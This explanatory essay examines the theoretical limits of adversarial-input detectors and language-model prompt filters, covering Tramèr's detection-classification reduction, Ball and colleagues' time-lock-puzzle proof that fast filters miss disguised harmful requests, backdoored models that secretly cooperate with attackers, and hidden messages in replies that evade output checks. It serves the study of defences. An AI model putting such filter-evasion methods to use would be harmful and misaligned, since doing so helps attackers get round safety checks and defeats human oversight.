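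For word substitutions, the distance between two texts of the same length can be the number of words that differ. Suppose D is robust to four substitutions on the earlier film review, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality", whose correct label is negative. An attacker replaces "contrived" with "engineered" and "situations" with "circumstances". If D accepts the altered review, D's label is correct, because two substitutions are within its limit of four. If D rejects the altered review, C searches all the texts that differ from that review by at most two words.

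This search always succeeds, because C can reach the original review by undoing both substitutions, and D accepts the original by the first condition.

C has no way of knowing which text is the original, and it may come across another accepted text first. It might leave "engineered circumstances" in place and change "totally" to "fully" and "estranged" to "detached". That text differs from the original by four words, two changed by the attacker and two by the search. The second condition covers it, so if D accepts it, D labels it negative. The same holds for any accepted text x′ that the search can reach, because of the triangle inequality:

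dist(x, x′) ≤ dist(x, x̂) + dist(x̂, x′) ≤ d/2 + d/2 = d

C can therefore return the label of any accepted text it finds. The distance halves because C must search as far from the altered text as the attacker moved from the original, or it might miss the original, and the two distances together must not exceed four.

No real detector is robust on every text, but the argument applies to each text separately. If D is robust to four substitutions on 75% of reviews, C correctly labels at least 75% of reviews after any two substitutions. Tramèr compares this to a standard result about error-correcting codes: a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

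The reverse also holds. Suppose a classifier is robust to two substitutions, and a detector rejects any text whose label changes somewhere within two substitutions of it. The detector accepts the original text, because the classifier labels every text that close to it correctly. If an attacked text is four substitutions from the original, undoing two of them gives a text that is two substitutions from both. The classifier labels this intermediate text correctly, so if it labels the attacked text incorrectly, the labels differ and the detector rejects the attacked text. Being allowed to reject texts therefore doubles the number of substitutions a system can withstand, if computing time is unlimited.

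### A test for surprising claims

C is usually too slow to use, but Tramèr turned the theorem into a test of published claims. Building C takes no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power, so a slow classifier far better than any existing one would be almost as surprising as a fast one. He acknowledges that nobody has proved extra computation can't help.

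Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors of image attacks. Where a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr estimated the share of images on which the detector was robust as at least

1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + victim model's ordinary error rate)

For one detector, published by Raghuram and colleagues in 2021, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves 56%. This result, for changes up to a distance of 4, implies a classifier that is right on 56% of images at a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was right on 10%. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art at the time, although none of their papers claimed such an advance.

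The most likely explanation is that the detectors were less robust than their papers suggested. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, so the rates in the formula overstated how well the detectors do in the worst case. Other researchers had already broken many of these detectors. The test itself shows only that each paper's claim is true if and only if the implied classifier exists.

Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. On one set of small images, the best classifier with a guarantee was robust on 39% of images, and the best detector with a guarantee was robust on 37% at twice the distance. Guarantees over larger distances can also produce many false positives. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector that caught every attack on images of handwritten digits. Its false-positive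 rate was below 3% for the smallest changes but reached about 80% for the largest.

None of the 14 detectors works on text. The test could apply to word-level detectors, but most of their published scores come from attacks that were not designed to evade them. Those scores are weak evidence of worst-case performance, so they can't be used in the formula as they stand.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) write in *Two Heads are Better than One* that later researchers have mostly used the theorem to cast doubt on strong claims about detectors. Their own paper also uses it to design a defence, which they describe as the theorem's first constructive application. Their system can reject inputs and sees the whole batch of unlabelled test images before labelling any. In theory, the option to reject lets such a system withstand changes three times as large as it could otherwise. In their experiments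 on photographs, it reached a robust accuracy of 73.9%, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result.

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that Tramèr's definition lets a detector reject a barely altered input without penalty. Their example is a detector for images of digits that rejected only 1.8% of unaltered images and did well by Tramèr's measure. But for 99.3% of the images, it rejected an altered version in which the change was only a twentieth as large as the attacks it was meant to withstand. An attacker could use such a detector to get harmless inputs blocked.

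Being able to reject texts helps a detector less under a stricter definition. Suppose a detector must withstand four substitutions but may not reject a text with only one or two. Chen and colleagues show how to build it from a classifier robust to three substitutions, whereas under Tramèr's definition a classifier robust to two is enough. They also prove that no detector can improve on their bound in the worst case.

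### Where the reduction stops

The search may be infeasible. If each of the 215 words in an average IMDb review has ten possible substitutes, about 2.3 million texts lie within two substitutions of the review. Word-level Differential Reaction would need about 500 million runs of the victim model to check them all. Allowing ten substitutions instead of two would raise the number of texts to about 5 × 10²⁶.

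The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which synonym lists can violate. An attacker might change "inexpensive" to "cheap", and the search might then change "cheap" to "shoddy". Each step uses a synonym, but "shoddy" is not a synonym of "inexpensive", so a detector designed for synonym swaps may offer no guarantee for the result. Tramèr describes a similar problem with attacks that paste a patch onto an image, where the usual measure of a patch's size isn't a true distance.

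Changes within the permitted distance must not alter the correct label. Four unrestricted substitutions can turn praise into criticism, and the detector should then accept the text with its new label. One of the 14 detectors was claimed to withstand changes to digit images that were larger than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of a different digit.

The theorem doesn't cover a jailbreak written from scratch, because such a prompt has neither a clean original nor a correct label. The CV with the hidden line comes closer to the theorem's setting. The CV without the line is the clean original, the recruiter's decision could serve as the label, and the number of inserted words could be the distance.

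### Models that can outwork their filters

A different kind of proof does cover prompts written from scratch. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that inspect prompts before they reach a language model. Their main theorem has three steps, and the order matters:

- Take any language model M, any set of harmful requests within certain size limits, and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts.
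- There exist a modified model M′ and a way of disguising the requests, such that M′ responds to a disguised request as M would to the open one. On nearly all the innocent prompts, M′ behaves exactly like M.
- No filter that is much faster than M′ can tell the disguised requests from the innocent prompts.

The filter's true-positive rate is almost equal to its false-positive rate, so if it flags 1% of innocent prompts, it catches about 1% of the disguised requests.

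The reason is that the model has more computing power than the filter. Suppose someone can quickly write a message that takes at least a million steps of calculation to read and looks random until then. A model that can run a million steps can decode the message and follow it, but a filter limited to a thousand steps can't distinguish it from noise. Cryptographers call such messages time-lock puzzles. They have good reasons to believe that secure ones exist but have not proved it, so the theorem depends on that assumption.

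"Much faster" here means that the filter's computation grows more slowly than t^ε, where t measures the model's computation and ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and the model could do a trillion steps, the filter would be limited to well under a million. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that always does a hundredth of the model's computation, because any fixed fraction of t eventually exceeds t^ε as t grows.

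The theorem concerns a model that Ball and colleagues designed for the proof, so it doesn't show that any existing model is vulnerable. They acknowledge that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts in 2016. The theorem is most relevant to a company that filters prompts for a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, because the supplier could have built in this kind of behaviour.

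Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes beyond what Ball and colleagues proved when it presents their result as showing that a system will always be vulnerable if it devotes less computing power to safety than to capability. The article also reports that other researchers, inspired by their work, got forbidden requests past the filters of several deployed models. This is evidence that the gap matters in practice, but only for the filters tested.

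### Stronger filters and checks on replies

Ball and colleagues also studied filters with more computing power, and filters that check the model's replies.

| What the filter checks | Filters covered | What the proof builds | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | much faster than the model | a model that spends time decoding disguised requests | time-lock puzzles |
| Prompts | any efficient filter | a model that shares a secret key with the attacker | one-way functions |
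| Prompts | any efficient filter | a model with a public key that the attacker uses | public-key encryption |
| Prompts and replies | any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | a model that disguises harmful replies, and a special standard of harm | time-lock puzzles |

"Efficient" means that the filter's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Under that definition, the second and third results cover filters as strong as the model, but only when the model is built to cooperate secretly with attackers. They leave open whether such a filter could protect a model that isn't built that way. Ball and colleagues question the value of a filter that strong, since a developer could use it in place of the model and would still have to make sure the filter was safe.

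Some deployed systems save computation by using a fast filter to select suspicious prompts for a slower one. The main theorem still applies to these systems, because the fast filter would select disguised requests no more often than innocent prompts, so the slower one would hardly ever receive them.

The theorem doesn't cover activation probes, because it applies only to filters that can't use the computation the model has already done on the prompt. It therefore leaves open whether a probe would catch the disguised requests.

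The result on replies depends on an unusual standard of harm that Ball and colleagues construct. It agrees with an ordinary standard on almost all of the original model's replies, but also counts a reply as harmful if it contains a particular kind of hidden message. Checking for such a message can take more computation than any efficient filter has. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a filter must miss openly written instructions for making a weapon. Ball and colleagues have in mind harm that is hard to recognise by reading, such as a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain groups of clients.

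*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) contains a related result about computer programs instead of prompts, which needs no cryptographic assumption. If a checker always correctly predicts whether a program will do something forbidden within its first T steps, the checker's running time must grow with T. Otherwise, for a large enough T, a program could run the checker on its own code and still have time to do the forbidden thing if the verdict was "permitted", or do nothing if it was "forbidden", making the checker wrong either way.

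### Impossibility claims that do not reach detectors

Some other results don't rule out detectors, although they sound as if they do. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

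However, the unprovable statement in Vassilev's argument is that every program that prints a certain forbidden prompt is longer than a certain length. A filter can block the prompt without knowing the length of the shortest such program. A filter that blocks everything would also stop every adversarial prompt, so any proof of NIST's claim has to require the filter to let harmless prompts through, and Vassilev's does not. The claim may still be true of useful filters. NIST's advice to keep looking for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover quickly is sensible either way.

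*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no system for rewriting prompts can make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and always rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. But the paper explicitly excludes classifiers that reject prompts, so the theorem places no limit on detectors.

*Jailbreak Paradox* (2024) argues that a perfect jailbreak classifier is impossible, but an imperfect detector can still be useful. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes this point about its own theorem that a filter must make infinitely many errors. Because there are infinitely many possible texts, the filter could still be wrong about only a tiny share of those it receives.

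### Whether the proofs favour specialised detectors

Neither Tramèr's theorem nor Ball and colleagues' gives a reason to prefer a specialised detector. Both concern worst-case attackers, who can design an attack to evade a specialised detector too. Tramèr's theorem holds for any distance, so it applies equally to a detector built only for word substitutions. The main theorem of Ball and colleagues applies to each harmful request separately, so even a fast filter that looks for disguised versions of a single request would fail on their model. Running many specialised filters side by side doesn't help, because together they form one filter, which the theorem also covers if it is still much faster than the model.

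The proofs also don't explain why detectors fail to transfer between fixed attacks, as Guided Perturbation Sensitivity did when trained on misspellings and tested on BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack wasn't designed to evade the detector, and a better detector might catch both kinds of attack.

An earlier theorem offers more support for specialising. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) describe a simple task in which a classifier must label each example positive or negative. Each example has one strong clue, which usually points to the correct label, and many weak clues, which lean slightly towards it. One attack flips the strong clue, and the other shifts every weak clue just enough to make it lean towards the wrong label.

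A classifier can resist either attack by relying on the clues that the attack doesn't change, but no classifier can resist both. If an attacker shifts the weak clues of a positive example, the strong clue usually points to positive and the weak clues lean negative. Flipping the strong clue of a negative example produces exactly the same result. A classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so its error rate averaged over both attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing. Tramèr later pointed out that the reduction extends this kind of trade-off to detectors.

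A specialised defence does better here only if the defender knows which attack is coming. If attackers can choose, the defender has to combine the two specialised classifiers, and the theorem still applies because the combination is itself a classifier. Tramèr and Boneh warn that combining two classifiers, each robust to one kind of attack, may produce a system robust to neither.

The task is artificial, and they say such examples don't prove that real data behave the same way. In their experiments on images, training one classifier against several kinds of attack usually added 5 to 10 percentage points to its error rate, compared with classifiers trained against a single kind. In the worst case, with three kinds of attack on images of digits, the combined classifier was right only about half the time. They also found that mixing two kinds of change in one image sometimes did more damage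 than using either alone, so a defence tested against each kind separately may still fail against the mixture.
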